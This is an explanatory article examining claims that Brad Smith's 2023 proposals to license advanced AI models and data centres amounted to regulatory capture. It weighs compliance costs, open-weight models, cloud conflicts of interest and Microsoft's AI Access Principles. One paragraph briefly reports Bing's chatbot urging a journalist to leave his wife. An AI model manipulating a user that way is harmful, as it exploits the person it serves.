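# Criticism of Brad Smith's AI licensing proposals as regulatory capture

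## What Smith proposed and what the charge of regulatory capture means

Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, speaks for the company on public policy. On 25 May 2023, at an event in Washington, he asked the United States government to create an agency that would license the most powerful AI models and the data centres that train and run them. Microsoft's *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*, published the same day, sets out the full scheme. Critics replied that such licences would protect Microsoft and its partner OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, from smaller rivals. They called this regulatory capture, which means that an industry shapes its own regulation to serve its interests over the public's.

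Microsoft had a large financial interest in the outcome. It was a major investor in OpenAI and also its supplier. In Iowa it had built a supercomputer for OpenAI's exclusive use, with more than 10,000 of the specialised chips needed to train AI. OpenAI developed its GPT models there, including GPT-4, its most advanced at the time. Microsoft ran GPT-4 on its cloud platform, Azure, and sold other companies access to it. Smith was therefore proposing rules for two markets, models and data centres, in which Microsoft and its partner were already incumbents.

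### The licensing scheme

The idea of a licence had reached Congress nine days earlier, on 16 May 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Its chair, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, opened the session as the first in a series "intended to write the rules of AI" (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2024). Altman suggested "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for models above a certain level of capability (The Washington Times, 2023), and proposed an agency to issue the licences. Microsoft's paper endorsed that call by name and added the detail that Altman's proposal lacked.

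Microsoft sorted its proposed rules by layer of technology. The top layer is applications, the products people use, such as a chatbot or a bank's lending software. For these, Microsoft wanted governments to enforce existing laws. For example, the ban on racial discrimination in mortgage lending would still apply to a bank that let AI make the decision. Regulators would need to hire people who understand AI, but the developer of an ordinary application would not need a licence.

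Microsoft wanted new law for a few of the models one layer down, which it called "highly capable." It gave two reasons. First, their abilities are hard to predict, and developers had sometimes discovered what a model could do only after a controlled release to users. Second, some future developers would be careless or hostile, so the public could not rely on the self-restraint of the companies then in the lead. Microsoft proposed to begin with a compute threshold, which would cover any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. It expected better algorithms to make that measure obsolete and wanted to replace it soon with a test of what a model can do. The company offered its expertise to help governments define which models would qualify.

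A developer that wanted a model licence would have to meet conditions of roughly this kind:

- notify the regulator before starting a large training run;
- assess the model's risks, looking above all for dangerous or unexpected new capabilities;
- have experts inside and outside the company test it extensively before release, with further checkpoints along the way;
- restrict its deployment according to the risk that remained;
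- monitor it after release, to confirm that the safeguards worked and that people kept control.

All of these conditions concern safety and security. None limits how many firms may hold a licence or makes approval depend on whether the market needs another model. If the scheme kept competitors out, it would do so through the cost of complying or the regulator's discretion.

The bottom layer is the data centre. Training a highly capable model takes a lot of specialised hardware in one place, which makes the data centre a convenient place to enforce the rules. Microsoft proposed a separate licence for data-centre operators that met standards for cybersecurity, physical security and safety design. Licence holders would also have continuing duties.

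The two licences are linked by an idea Microsoft took from banking. Under "know your customer" (KYC) rules, a bank must verify who its customers are, judge how risky each one is and watch their transactions for signs of money laundering or terrorist finance. Microsoft extended this to what it called KY3C, or know your cloud, your customers and your content. Knowing the cloud is the duty of the developer of a highly capable model. *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (Smith, 2023), Smith's written testimony to the Senate that September, says the developer would have to use licensed data centres. The company that deals directly with the user would have to know the customer, at least for sensitive uses. Knowing the content means labelling AI-generated images, video and audio so that the public can recognise them.

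The cloud duty matters most for the argument about competition. It would require even a developer that met every safety condition to deploy its model in a licensed data centre, either its own or one rented from a company such as Microsoft.

### The Senate framework

In early September 2023 Blumenthal and the subcommittee's senior Republican, Josh Hawley, put forward a one-page outline for an American AI law. Its first item was a licensing regime run by an independent oversight body. The regime would cover companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, according to the text from Blumenthal's office. These companies would register with the body, which could audit them, and maintain programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and reporting harmful incidents. The outline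 also covered legal liability, export controls, transparency and consumer protection.

Smith testified in favour of licensing on 12 September. "Let's require licenses for advanced AI models and uses in high-risk scenarios," he told the senators, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's hearing record, *Oversight of A.I.* (2025). Quartz's *US lawmakers want regulations for high-risk AI models* (2023) reports that he called licences "indispensable" in such cases and compared them to a driving licence. His testimony went further than the May paper, which had left applications to existing law. But he cautioned in his written testimony that Congress would have to think hard about the effect on open-source models, which anyone can download and run.

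The senators anticipated the risk of capture. In their outline, they called for strong conflict-of-interest rules for the oversight body's staff "to mitigate capture and revolving door concerns", the latter referring to people moving between an agency and the companies it oversees. Smith endorsed the framework that included this clause. He also agreed with the senators that Congress should replace Section 230, the law that shields internet companies from liability for what their users post, with an approach better suited to AI. A company that wanted only protection from competitors would have had little reason to support that change, although endorsing an outline is much easier than complying with a statute.

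Blumenthal hoped to have legislation ready by the end of 2023. A year after the framework's release, AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, still listed it as a proposal (*Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, 2023). In September 2025 the two senators introduced a different bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers to submit advanced systems for testing before deployment and penalize those who refused, according to MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*.

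### The charge, and where the idea comes from

The objection to Smith's plan appeared on the afternoon of the launch, in Fortune magazine's report, Kahn's *Microsoft* (2023). Kahn expected the plan to be controversial because "some" feared regulatory capture, in which large companies use rules and licences to keep competitors out. He did not name these critics, but he wrote that their fear concerned Microsoft, OpenAI and Google, which all faced growing competition from open-source models. GeekWire made a similar point without attributing it to others, noting that Microsoft had nearly 350 people working on AI governance and that few other companies could match that if they had to apply to a licensing agency. Altman had already answered the charge for OpenAI, saying that the company did not favour regulatory capture and wanted the open-source community to thrive.

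The theory behind the charge goes back to the Chicago economist George Stigler. His 1971 paper *The theory of economic regulation* argues that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Stigler treated regulation as something that industries buy from politicians with votes and money. He argued that industries most often want control over who may enter the market. They prefer this to cash because a subsidy attracts newcomers who claim a share of it, whereas a limit on entry keeps the gains among existing firms. He cited the board that regulated American airlines, which had not allowed any new trunk carriers since its creation in 1938, and federal control over deposit insurance, which had cut the rate at which new banks opened by 60 percent.

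Stigler also described limits on what an industry can get from regulation, and his theory does not guarantee that the largest company wins. Small firms often have more influence in politics than in the market. For example, when the government rationed the right to import oil, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input, while the largest received 3.8 percent. Public procedures are also slow and expensive, and they give powerful outsiders a say in the industry's affairs.

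Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture". Later scholars applied the phrase to his argument and then defined it more narrowly. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) say capture occurs when an industry, by its own "intent and action", repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's interest. To show capture, a critic must first give an account of the public interest that others could dispute, then show that policy moved away from it, and finally show that the industry intended the shift and did enough to cause it.

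Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off if the government scrapped the regulation or replaced it entirely, from weak capture, where industry influence makes a rule less beneficial but still worth having. A critic who proved that Microsoft had shaped a licensing law in its own favour would therefore still have to show how severe the capture was before concluding that there should be no licences.

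### Three claims under one name

People who accuse Smith of regulatory capture may be making any of three claims, which they often don't distinguish. They may mean that licences would favour incumbents, that incumbents would steer the agency that issues licences, or that Microsoft asked for licences because they would favour Microsoft. Each claim needs its own evidence, because each can be true while the others are false.

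The claim about effects is the easiest to support. Supporting it requires figures on compliance costs for firms of different sizes, a clear view of which developers the threshold would cover, and the record of comparable licensing regimes. The claim can be true even of a rule that everybody should want. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman, who extended Stigler's theory. American drug law requires companies to prove that new medicines are safe and effective, and large firms bear the expense far more easily than small ones. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, and their costs drove many small banks out of business. Almost any rule leaves some firms better off than others, so showing that some firms benefit proves little about how the rule came to be.

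Control is harder to establish, and in 2023 nobody could have established it, because the agency did not exist. Direct evidence would come from an agency's decisions: a pattern of rulings that departed from its public purpose, and proof that the industry had brought them about. Without an agency, a critic can only forecast capture from the proposed design: who would supply the technical knowledge, who would set the threshold and where the staff would come from. Carpenter and Moss give an example of such a forecast being mistaken for proof. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney assured a railway president that the new Interstate Commerce Commission could be made "of great use to the railroads", and scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof that the railways captured it. The letter proves only that one interested observer expected them to. The same caution applies to Altman's hearing,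 where, Kahn recounts, a senator suggested that Altman might run the new agency himself, and Altman declined and offered to send a list of candidates. Many people found the senators' deference alarming, with some reason, but deference at a hearing falls well short of control of a regulator.

Stigler was willing to infer motive from results. In a later note, which Carpenter and Moss quote, he wrote that "the truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects". His best-known evidence shows why this is risky. In the early 1930s, American states set stricter weight limits on lorries where railway hauls were short, which is where lorries competed with trains most directly, and Stigler attributed this to the railways' influence. Carrigan and Coglianese relay a rival explanation, that states with long hauls may have had fewer people, so heavy lorries endangered fewer of them. Both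 explanations fit the pattern. To show why Microsoft wanted licences, a critic would need internal documents, a record of what its lobbyists asked for in private, or conduct that only one motive would explain.

Google, which had as much to gain as anyone from a barrier to entry, published its own policy paper in the same month but did not ask for a new agency. It wanted existing regulators to update their rules and report on gaps in the law, which Kahn thought might lead to a new body later. This counts against the idea that licensing was a shared project of the large AI companies. It is weaker evidence about Microsoft, whose position differed at least in that its closest partner had just asked the Senate for licensing.

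## How a model licence could shut out smaller and open-weight developers

Much of the cost of a licence would be the same for small and large developers. A firm of twenty people and a firm of two hundred thousand would both have to test their model for dangerous capabilities, bring in outside experts, secure their systems and answer the regulator's questions. If this cost an illustrative $5 million per model, it would add 5 percent to the cost of a $100 million project and 100 percent to the cost of a $5 million project. The larger firm could also spread the cost over more customers. Such fixed costs would favour incumbents even if the regulator treated every applicant alike.

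Americans for Prosperity's *Congress should not create Sam Altman's regulatory moat for AI*, published in the week of Altman's Senate testimony, applies this reasoning to OpenAI. The free-market campaign group argued that Altman could easily support a licence because his company was already established and had billions of dollars in backing. It also expected start-ups to stay below whatever size triggered the compliance costs. Under a compute threshold, that would mean training models just below the limit, which would let a start-up survive but not challenge the leaders' best products. The group did not mention Microsoft, whose plan came out the following week.

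Tim Wu, a Columbia law professor who had helped design President Biden's antitrust policy, spent part of 2023 urging officials to look at concrete harms rather than abstract risks, according to Data Center Knowledge. In a New York Times essay that November, quoted by Axios, he wrote that the strictest regulation would leave "only companies like Google, Microsoft, Apple and their closest partners" competing. He added that it might be no coincidence that these companies and their partners had been the strongest advocates of regulation. This suspicion fits Microsoft and OpenAI better than Google, which had not asked for a new agency. IBM, another large incumbent, warned that licensing would be "an enormous obstacle", Axios (2023) reported.

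The opponents had money at stake too. Meta, Andreessen Horowitz (a venture capital firm) and others signed a letter objecting even to the reporting duties in Biden's executive order on AI, which were much lighter than a licence. Meta was releasing its own models for others to use, and the investors had money in start-ups that regulation could hurt.

### How a fixed threshold reaches smaller firms

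Microsoft could answer that the $5 million project would never need a licence, because it wanted to license only highly capable models and a compute threshold would at first exempt everyone else. But computation gets cheaper, so each year a fixed threshold covers developers with smaller budgets.

Suppose the threshold is an amount of computation that initially costs $100 million, roughly what GPT-4 may have cost to train according to *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023). Suppose also that the price of computation halves every year while the licence still costs $5 million. These figures are again illustrative.

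| Years after the rule takes effect | Cost of a training run at the threshold | Licence as a share of that cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | 5% |
| 1 | $50 million | 10% |
| 2 | $25 million | 20% |
| 3 | $12.5 million | 40% |

After three years, the rule would apply to developers with an eighth of the original budget, and the licence would cost them eight times as large a share of their budget.

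Cheaper chips let smaller firms train models above the computation threshold, but better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less computation and so stay below it. Microsoft foresaw this, which is why it wanted to move to a test of capability. Such a test would cover those models, but it would also subject small developers to licensing sooner, because cheaper chips and better algorithms both lower the cost of reaching a given capability.

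Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) report in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* that the cost of training an image classifier to a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, which works out to a halving about every 15 months. They also estimate that Falcon, then one of the best open-weight language models, cost less than $1 million to train. Training took 384 chips and 60 days, which would cost between $0.8 million and $2.3 million at the rental prices they quote, so their estimate assumes a price near the bottom of the range. Training costs are clearly falling, but the rate is less certain for large language models, which are very different from image classifiers.

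A government could avoid the problem by raising the threshold as costs fall, so that it always covered only the few leading models. Small developers would then stay exempt, but the higher threshold would also exempt models that regulators had thought dangerous enough to license a few years earlier, even though the release of better models does not make older ones safer.

### Open weights and the duty to know the customer

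A developer that offers its model as an online service runs it on servers it controls, so it can check who opens an account, watch for suspicious requests, suspend users and change the safeguards overnight. Smith described such a system, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, to the senators in September 2023. A classifier picks out dangerous questions, such as how to build a bomb, and further instructions stop the model from answering. Smith said that when a journalist got the chatbot to urge him to leave his wife, Microsoft fixed the fault the next day.

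An open-weight developer gives up these controls on the day of release. William Dally, chief scientist of the chip maker Nvidia, who testified alongside Smith, said that the parameters of even very large models would fit on a large USB drive, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record. Anyone who has the file can run the model without the developer's filters, retrain it for another purpose and pass on copies. The developer does not know who these people are and cannot take the file back.

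An open-weight developer could meet some of the conditions in Microsoft's plan, such as notifying the regulator of a training run, assessing the risks and letting experts test the model before release. But it could not verify its customers, monitor how they use the model or guarantee that the model runs only in licensed data centres. A government subsidy or lower fee could help a small closed developer comply, but an open-weight developer could comply only if it stopped publishing its weights. Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, argues that if two models were trained identically on the same data, the closed one could win approval but the open one could never offer the same guarantees, because anybody could retrain it.

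Smith's written testimony puts the customer duty first on the operator of the cloud where a highly capable model runs, and extends it to the developer only in some scenarios. If Congress had put the whole duty on cloud operators, an open-weight developer could have published its model and left the checks to the companies hosting it. But the "know your cloud" duty would largely rule this out, because nobody can guarantee that a publicly available model will run only in licensed data centres. Smith told the senators that Microsoft was building safeguards into its data centres so that open-source models could run there safely. That would help people who rent from Microsoft, but it would also make open models more dependent on the large cloud providers.

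Open-weight developers fail these duties because nobody controls their models after release. That lack of control also worries people who favour licensing, so excluding such models may be the purpose of the rule rather than an unfair side effect. Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which does not single out Microsoft in its opening argument, concedes that malicious people can abuse open models. It argues that public access and scrutiny nevertheless make technology safer, and it calls the belief that only tight proprietary control can prevent large-scale harm "naive at best, dangerous at worst". Scrutiny does help people find flaws, but it is less useful after that, because a developer who publishes a corrected model cannot withdraw the old one. This hardly matters if the model can only write decent marketing copy, but it matters a great deal if the model can help design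 a pathogen. A rule that kept such a dangerous model off the internet would hurt its developer, but that harm would not be evidence of capture.

### Unenforceable and exclusionary at once

Several critics argued both that governments could not enforce a licence and that it would concentrate the industry. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, criticised Microsoft's framework within four days of its launch, in an essay titled *Microsoft's New AI Regulatory Framework & the Coming Battle over Computational Control*. TIME's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI* reports his wider objections to licensing: it could stifle innovation, finding unlicensed developers would take "Orwellian" surveillance, and China would probably not follow the same rules. Narayanan and Kapoor expected malicious developers to ignore the law. Howard pointed out that gaming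 computers contain the same type of chip that trains AI models, and that volunteers could pool these computers over the internet.

These two objections conflict, because a licence keeps nobody out of the market if anyone can train a powerful model undetected. Both can hold only if the law binds some developers and not others, which is likely. A start-up cannot openly sell an unlicensed model because it needs investors and customers, but a criminal group or a hostile government needs neither. A badly enforced licence could therefore do most of the damage to competition while providing only part of the safety benefit.

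Narayanan and Kapoor allow that a licence could "buy a few years of time" at most. Those years could be worth having if governments used them to prepare. The two remained sceptical in a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, where they called attempts to limit who has powerful AI brittle because such attempts rely "on a single chokepoint". They would rather spread defences across society.

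Tom Wheeler oversaw more than three million radio spectrum licences as chairman of the Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024), he addresses "the Altman/Smith proposal" and calls a licence inherently anti-competitive. He writes that broadcast licences were supposed to promote competition and a diversity of voices, but that the industry gradually got those obligations weakened or removed, and the licences came to protect the businesses that held them. Brookings discloses that Microsoft, Google and Meta are among its donors.

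Every radio licence shuts out a rival, because two stations cannot broadcast on the same frequency in the same place. Microsoft's plan set no limit on the number of AI licences, so this part of Wheeler's comparison does not carry over, and he himself notes that AI models are not scarce in the way that airwaves are. His comparison with pirate radio works better. The commission uses vehicles with direction-finding equipment to find illegal stations, one of which was a laptop and a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. Wheeler expected "pirate AI" to flourish in the same way, using free models that people can modify at home. It would be harder to catch, since a model running on a private computer gives off no signal to trace.

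Wheeler wanted a new federal agency and standards of behaviour for all AI providers, without licences. That is close to two-thirds of what Smith was asking for, so Wheeler objected to the licence as a tool rather than to strict regulation.

### Smith's replies, and the academic's virus

After the September hearing, GeekWire put the fixed-cost objection to Smith, that only so many companies would have the lawyers and money to get through a licensing process. Smith agreed that this was critical. He said that Microsoft would not require a licence for everything and that lawmakers had to consider how onerous the process should be. He said a regime open in effect to only a few companies "would be a huge step backwards". But he did not explain in the published interview how the law would prevent this, for instance through lower fees for small applicants or a deadline for the agency's decision.

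Smith's main protection for small firms was therefore the narrow scope of the licence. At the hearing, Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia, questioned him about that scope, asking whether the law should cover whichever models were the most powerful at a given moment or every model above a fixed level of capability or power. Smith called this one of the critical questions. He said a system like GPT-4 might do 10,000 things well and was relatively easy to regulate because there would be only one, two or perhaps ten like it. He then asked the senator to imagine an academic who builds an open-source model that does only four things well and needs fewer chips and less data. If someone could use that model to create "the next virus that could spread around the planet", Smith said, it would need safety controls as well.

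Smith described a "conundrum": he did not want to make a licence so difficult to get that only a few big companies could have one, or to require one from people who did not need it.

The example undermines his reply to GeekWire. A rule that exempts models that are cheap to train would miss the academic's virus model, and extending the rule to cover it would bring university laboratories into the licensing system. Smith's reason for widening the scope is safety and has nothing to do with Microsoft's profits. A model's danger depends on what it can do, and its training budget is only a rough measure of that, so anyone who takes the safety argument seriously will be tempted to extend licences beyond frontier models. Critics could therefore predict that licensing would spread without assuming bad faith.

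The burden on small developers would depend on how they had to prove that their models were harmless. If the agency offered a cheap, standard test for help with biological weapons, most could take it and continue their work. If each had to commission a full safety assessment to show that it needed no licence, the exemption would cost nearly as much as the licence.

Ossoff also asked whether the licence would cover training a model, selling access to it or using it. Smith answered that it would mostly cover deployment, although a developer might have to tell the regulator when a training run began and ended. He compared the process to aviation, where the government certifies a new Boeing aircraft before an airline can fly it. In Ossoff's example of Microsoft Office using a GPT model, the model would need the licence. This would spare the many start-ups that build products on someone else's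 model from needing a licence, at least in ordinary uses. It would do little to help open-weight developers, because publishing a model's weights amounts to deploying it everywhere at once.

Dally gave Ossoff a different answer, saying he wanted academics and entrepreneurs to be able to release models without huge barriers. He would regulate uses with serious consequences, such as choosing a medical procedure. Nvidia had its own reasons to prefer this, since it sells chips to developers of every size. His approach would lift the burden from small developers, but it offers little protection in Smith's example of the academic, whose model would cause harm when used by someone who ignored the rules on use.

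The senators did not press Smith on these points in their written questions. All seven questions came from Hawley and dealt with Microsoft's work in China, personal data and the age limit for Bing's chatbot. In one answer, Microsoft (2023) supported the National AI Research Resource, a public scheme to give academics the computing power for advanced research. The scheme would help a university train a model, but not get a licence for it.

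### How much competition a licence could destroy

A barrier to entry does most harm in a market that newcomers could otherwise enter. In 2023 the researchers Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek thought that the market for the most capable models tended towards natural monopoly, meaning that one firm could supply everyone more cheaply than several could. Training such a model is very expensive, but serving one more customer costs little, so the firm with the most customers has the lowest average cost. By November 2024 they described fierce competition among the leading developers, although they still saw economies of scale that could concentrate the market later. A 2026 essay in the Minnesota Law Review went further and argued that fast followers, the firms that match a leader's advance soon afterwards, keep entry open.

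If the 2023 view had proved right, a licence would have made little difference at the frontier, because cost alone would have kept newcomers out. The case for regulation would also have been stronger, because customers of a monopoly cannot punish it by leaving. The later findings make the critics' worry more serious, because they mean that there is real competition that a licence could reduce. A fixed threshold would also especially affect fast followers. They reach a given capability after the leader and usually for less money, so the same licence would take a larger share of their budget.

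### An American licence and Chinese models

The effect of an American licence would also depend on developers abroad. Suppose the best open-weight model is Chinese and trails the best closed American models by three months, with American open-weight models further behind.

A licence that bound only American developers would restrict American open-weight developers but not their stronger foreign competitors. Closed American companies could also lose their lead. If approval took four months and Chinese progress did not depend on studying released American models, a comparable Chinese model would be available a month before the American one. Dally gave the senators a similar warning in 2023, saying that if people could not create models in the United States, "they'll create them somewhere else". Smith expected international coordination to begin among like-minded governments, which would probably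 not include China.

Congress could instead require a licence for any highly capable model deployed in the United States, whatever its origin. American cloud companies could then host a Chinese model only if somebody obtained a licence for it, and an open-weight developer in China would be no more able to meet the conditions than one in California. Many American businesses would lose a cheap alternative to the closed models that Microsoft and OpenAI sell. Individuals could still download the weights from abroad, and the government has no way to recall copied files that compares with its power over a company within its reach. In June 2026, for example, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide, as Fortune (2026) reported.

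Microsoft's commercial interest in licensing would therefore depend on which version Congress chose. If only American developers needed a licence, Microsoft would face unlicensed foreign competitors, even in the United States. Requiring a licence for every model deployed in the country would protect it there, but not in countries where customers could still use unlicensed Chinese models.

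## Licensed data centres and Microsoft's AI Access Principles

A developer with a model licence would still have needed a licensed data centre to run its model, and Microsoft already owned some of the world's largest data centres. Microsoft would have rented computing power to other developers through Azure and carried out some of the government's checks on them, while it and OpenAI sold competing models. This conflict of interest would have existed even if every developer could afford a model licence.

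### What an operator would have to do

An operator would first have to meet the security standards for a data-centre licence. After that, Microsoft suggested several continuing duties:

- protect the models from attack, and exchange intelligence about threats with the developer and the regulator;
- carry out KYC checks on those who use a model for sensitive purposes;
- help the regulator confirm that developers hold the right licences, and possibly report any use of computing power large enough for a major training run;
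- help enforce export controls;
- be able to step in if the safeguards fail on an AI system that controls critical infrastructure, such as an electricity grid.

A cloud company already guards its buildings and can see how many chips each customer is using, so some of these requirements would change little. The duty to check licences and report training runs would matter more, because it would place the operator between a developer and the regulator.

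If a start-up rented 5,000 of Azure's chips to train a new model, Microsoft might have to ask for proof of a licence and tell the regulator about the run. Its compliance staff would know who was training a large model, and when, months before the public did. If they told the people who build Microsoft's own models, Microsoft could adjust its plans. The compliance staff could also delay a competitor by asking for more paperwork than the law required. A rival could reasonably fear this even if Microsoft had proposed the checks purely for safety. Banks raise less concern when they make similar checks, because a bank seldom competes with the business it is checking.

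Microsoft compared its scheme to the regulation of telecommunications networks. Many countries require a dominant telephone company to connect its rivals' customers on fair terms, but Microsoft's list contained no equivalent duty. Microsoft did not propose that operators accept every licensed developer, charge competitors the same prices as partners, or separate the staff who make the checks from those who sell models. Congress could have added such duties without weakening the safety rules.

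### Several vendors, or a cloud of one's own

In response to the worry about dependence, Microsoft wrote that developers "would have several vendors from which to choose", and that a developer could also build its own cloud if it met the standards. A power company could likewise run AI on its own machines if it met them. The law would therefore not force anyone to rent from Microsoft.

Building is expensive, however. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), concludes that only the richest companies can afford to build data centres. It cites Meta, which spent about $27 billion on them in 2024, though a single licensed site would cost less because Meta was building for billions of users. At an illustrative $30,000 each, 10,000 advanced chips, about as many as Microsoft's Iowa supercomputer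 had, would cost $300 million, or three times what GPT-4 may have cost to train. An owner also has to keep the machines busy after training ends or lose money on them, while a developer that rents can stop paying.

Most developers would therefore rent. Corrigan writes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft control two-thirds of the global cloud market, and all three also develop AI models, so a developer renting from any of them would be paying a competitor. The more valuable alternatives are companies that mainly rent out computing power, such as CoreWeave, but a licence could push some of them out of the market by raising their costs. This effect would probably be smaller than it would be for model developers. For example, a $5 million security programme would add less than 2 percent to the cost of $300 million worth of chips.

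Developers would also have less choice after signing a contract than before. Corrigan explains that the large clouds are not interoperable, so a developer that moves has to adapt its software and retrain its staff. The old provider may charge "egress fees" for transferring data out, or hold the developer to a restrictive contract. The developer's own customers also limit its choice, because large businesses are often tied to one cloud and prefer AI tools that work smoothly inside it.

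### Whether control of the cloud brings control of models

Corrigan argues that cloud owners can use their position to "pick winners and losers" among AI developers. They can offer cheap computing power to start-ups that give them shares or technology in return, and overcharge the rest. They can also study what succeeds on their platforms and copy it.

Corrigan's main example of such a partnership is Microsoft's deal with OpenAI. In January 2023 Microsoft agreed to invest $10 billion in cash and computing credits. OpenAI made Azure its exclusive cloud provider and gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to use its models in Microsoft products. It also promised Microsoft 75 percent of its profits until the investment was repaid, and 49 percent after that. Corrigan thinks Microsoft probably could have won these terms only because OpenAI needed Azure so badly.

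The deal shows that owning a cloud gave Microsoft bargaining power over a developer, but not that Microsoft used the cloud to harm OpenAI's competitors. On that point, Corrigan mostly describes what cloud companies could do. In his closest example of Microsoft's actual conduct, the company raised the price of access to its Bing search service soon after announcing that it would add OpenAI's models to Bing. DuckDuckGo, a smaller search engine that relied on that access, was about to release its own AI search product. The timing is suspicious, but Microsoft could have raised the price simply because AI had made search data more valuable.

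In *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (2026), Jonathan Barnett, a law professor at the University of Southern California, disputes the theory behind Corrigan's argument. Under that theory, which lawyers call monopoly leverage, a firm that dominates one market uses its position to dominate a neighbouring one. Barnett relies on a critique that Robert Bork and Richard Posner made influential in the 1970s. They argued that a monopolist can already collect its full profit in the market it controls, so it gains nothing by taking over the next one.

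Suppose customers will pay $100 for an AI service, and a developer's costs, apart from computing, are $20. A cloud monopolist can charge that developer up to $80 for computing. If it drives the developer out and does the same work at the same cost, it still earns $80. If the developer could do the work for $10, the monopolist could charge up to $90, and would earn less by driving the developer out. On this reasoning, a cloud owner should welcome efficient developers.

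As an exception, Barnett accepts that an incumbent can harm competition by cutting rivals off from something they need, so that a newcomer has to enter two markets at once. His example is Microsoft in the 1990s, when Netscape's web browser threatened the dominance of Windows. Microsoft included its own browser with Windows at no extra charge and made near-exclusive deals with the main distributors of browsers. Netscape later lost its independence when AOL bought it. Barnett considers the court case over Microsoft's conduct economically sound in principle, though he thinks people can still debate whether the harm outweighed the benefit of a free browser.

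Barnett doubts that the exception fits AI, and his best evidence is the end of OpenAI's exclusive commitment to Azure. In January 2025 the two companies replaced it with a right of first refusal, which let Microsoft bid first for OpenAI's business. OpenAI signed cloud deals with Google and CoreWeave that June, and Microsoft gave up that right in October. He adds that without Microsoft's money and computing power, OpenAI "might still be a relatively unknown startup".

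Microsoft could not keep OpenAI as an exclusive customer. But OpenAI was an unusually attractive customer. ChatGPT had about 75 percent of its American market by December 2025. A start-up with no revenue has much less bargaining power, and Corrigan's points about the cost of switching apply more strongly to it.

Barnett was also describing a market where nobody needs the government's permission to rent out computing power. Under Microsoft's plan, a developer that found no independent licensed operator would have to pay a competitor or build its own data centre. Building one would mean entering two markets at once, which Barnett agrees can be harmful. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how many independent operators would have licences.

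### Microsoft's promises to its rivals

Microsoft addressed competition in AI on 26 February 2024, when Smith announced its AI Access Principles at the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona. The company acknowledged that regulators were asking who could compete and that the necessary chips were expensive and scarce.

Smith presented the principles as a successor to the Windows Principles of 2006, which Microsoft published after more than 15 years of controversy and litigation over Windows. He recalled that after he launched those earlier principles, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law, told him Microsoft would probably have avoided many problems by publishing them ten years sooner. With AI, Smith was acting much earlier in the market's development.

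Smith began with five general goals, or "tenets". Microsoft would encourage innovation and competition, obey the law, form many partnerships, support the customers and countries that depend on its technology, and discuss new AI products with governments before finishing them. He then set out eleven principles. Some concern security, training for workers or the environment, and one concerns mobile network operators. Five directly concern companies that compete with Microsoft or OpenAI.

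| What Microsoft promised | What it left open |
|---|---|
| To expand Azure so that it can train and run more models, open and proprietary, large and small | How it would share out scarce chips, and at what price |
| To offer public interfaces through which applications on any cloud can use the models on Azure | Whether those models would be available on other clouds |
| To let developers sell through Azure's marketplace, with a "modest fee" if they use its payment system, or directly to customers | How large the fee could become |
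| Not to use non-public data from developers' models on Azure to compete with those models | How an outsider could detect a breach |
| To let customers export their data to another cloud | The cost of adapting software, and fees wherever the law allows them |

Microsoft's promise about non-public data addresses Corrigan's concern about copying. It would matter even more under a data-centre licence, which would give Microsoft more information about its rivals. It is also the hardest promise to verify, because outsiders can read the documentation for a public interface or compare marketplace fees, but they cannot see what Microsoft's employees do with confidential data.

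Microsoft described the principles as "a self-regulatory initiative", named no outside body to audit or enforce them, and set no penalty for breaking them. A regulator might be able to treat a broken public promise as deception, but it would first need evidence. Microsoft also made all eleven principles subject to "objective and effective standards" for complying with its legal obligations and protecting the public. Some such condition is necessary to keep Azure from hosting models that help people make weapons. But Microsoft would initially decide when safety justified turning a developer away, even if that developer was a competitor.

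Smith discussed several new laws in the announcement, including the European Union's AI Act, but not the licences he had requested nine months earlier. If Congress had adopted the licensing plan, Microsoft would have been legally required to keep unlicensed highly capable models off Azure, and it could have done so without breaking any of the principles. Its promise of broad access would then have covered only developers the government had licensed. The announcement would have been a natural place to explain how Azure would treat competitors while checking their licences.

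### Mistral and the interest of a cloud owner

On the same day, Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral, a French developer known for open-weight models. Mistral would train its next models on Azure's computers, and Azure customers would be able to buy access to Mistral's premium models. Azure already offered about 1,600 models, about 1,500 of them open source, according to Axios' *Microsoft shifts AI focus off Sam Altman*.

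Smith told Axios that Microsoft could not win at AI alone, and called the move towards open-source developers a "big change". He described Altman as brilliant but compared him to Gutenberg, whose printing press soon outgrew its inventor. Axios thought Microsoft wanted regulators to see its investment in OpenAI as one part of a much larger and more varied business. The timing suited Microsoft, because competition authorities had by then taken an interest in the partnership.

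The Mistral deal counts against the simplest version of the capture charge, that Microsoft wanted as few AI developers as possible. Microsoft earns money from every developer that rents its machines, including those that compete with its partner OpenAI. If a model licence had stopped Mistral from offering its best models, Azure would have lost some of that business.

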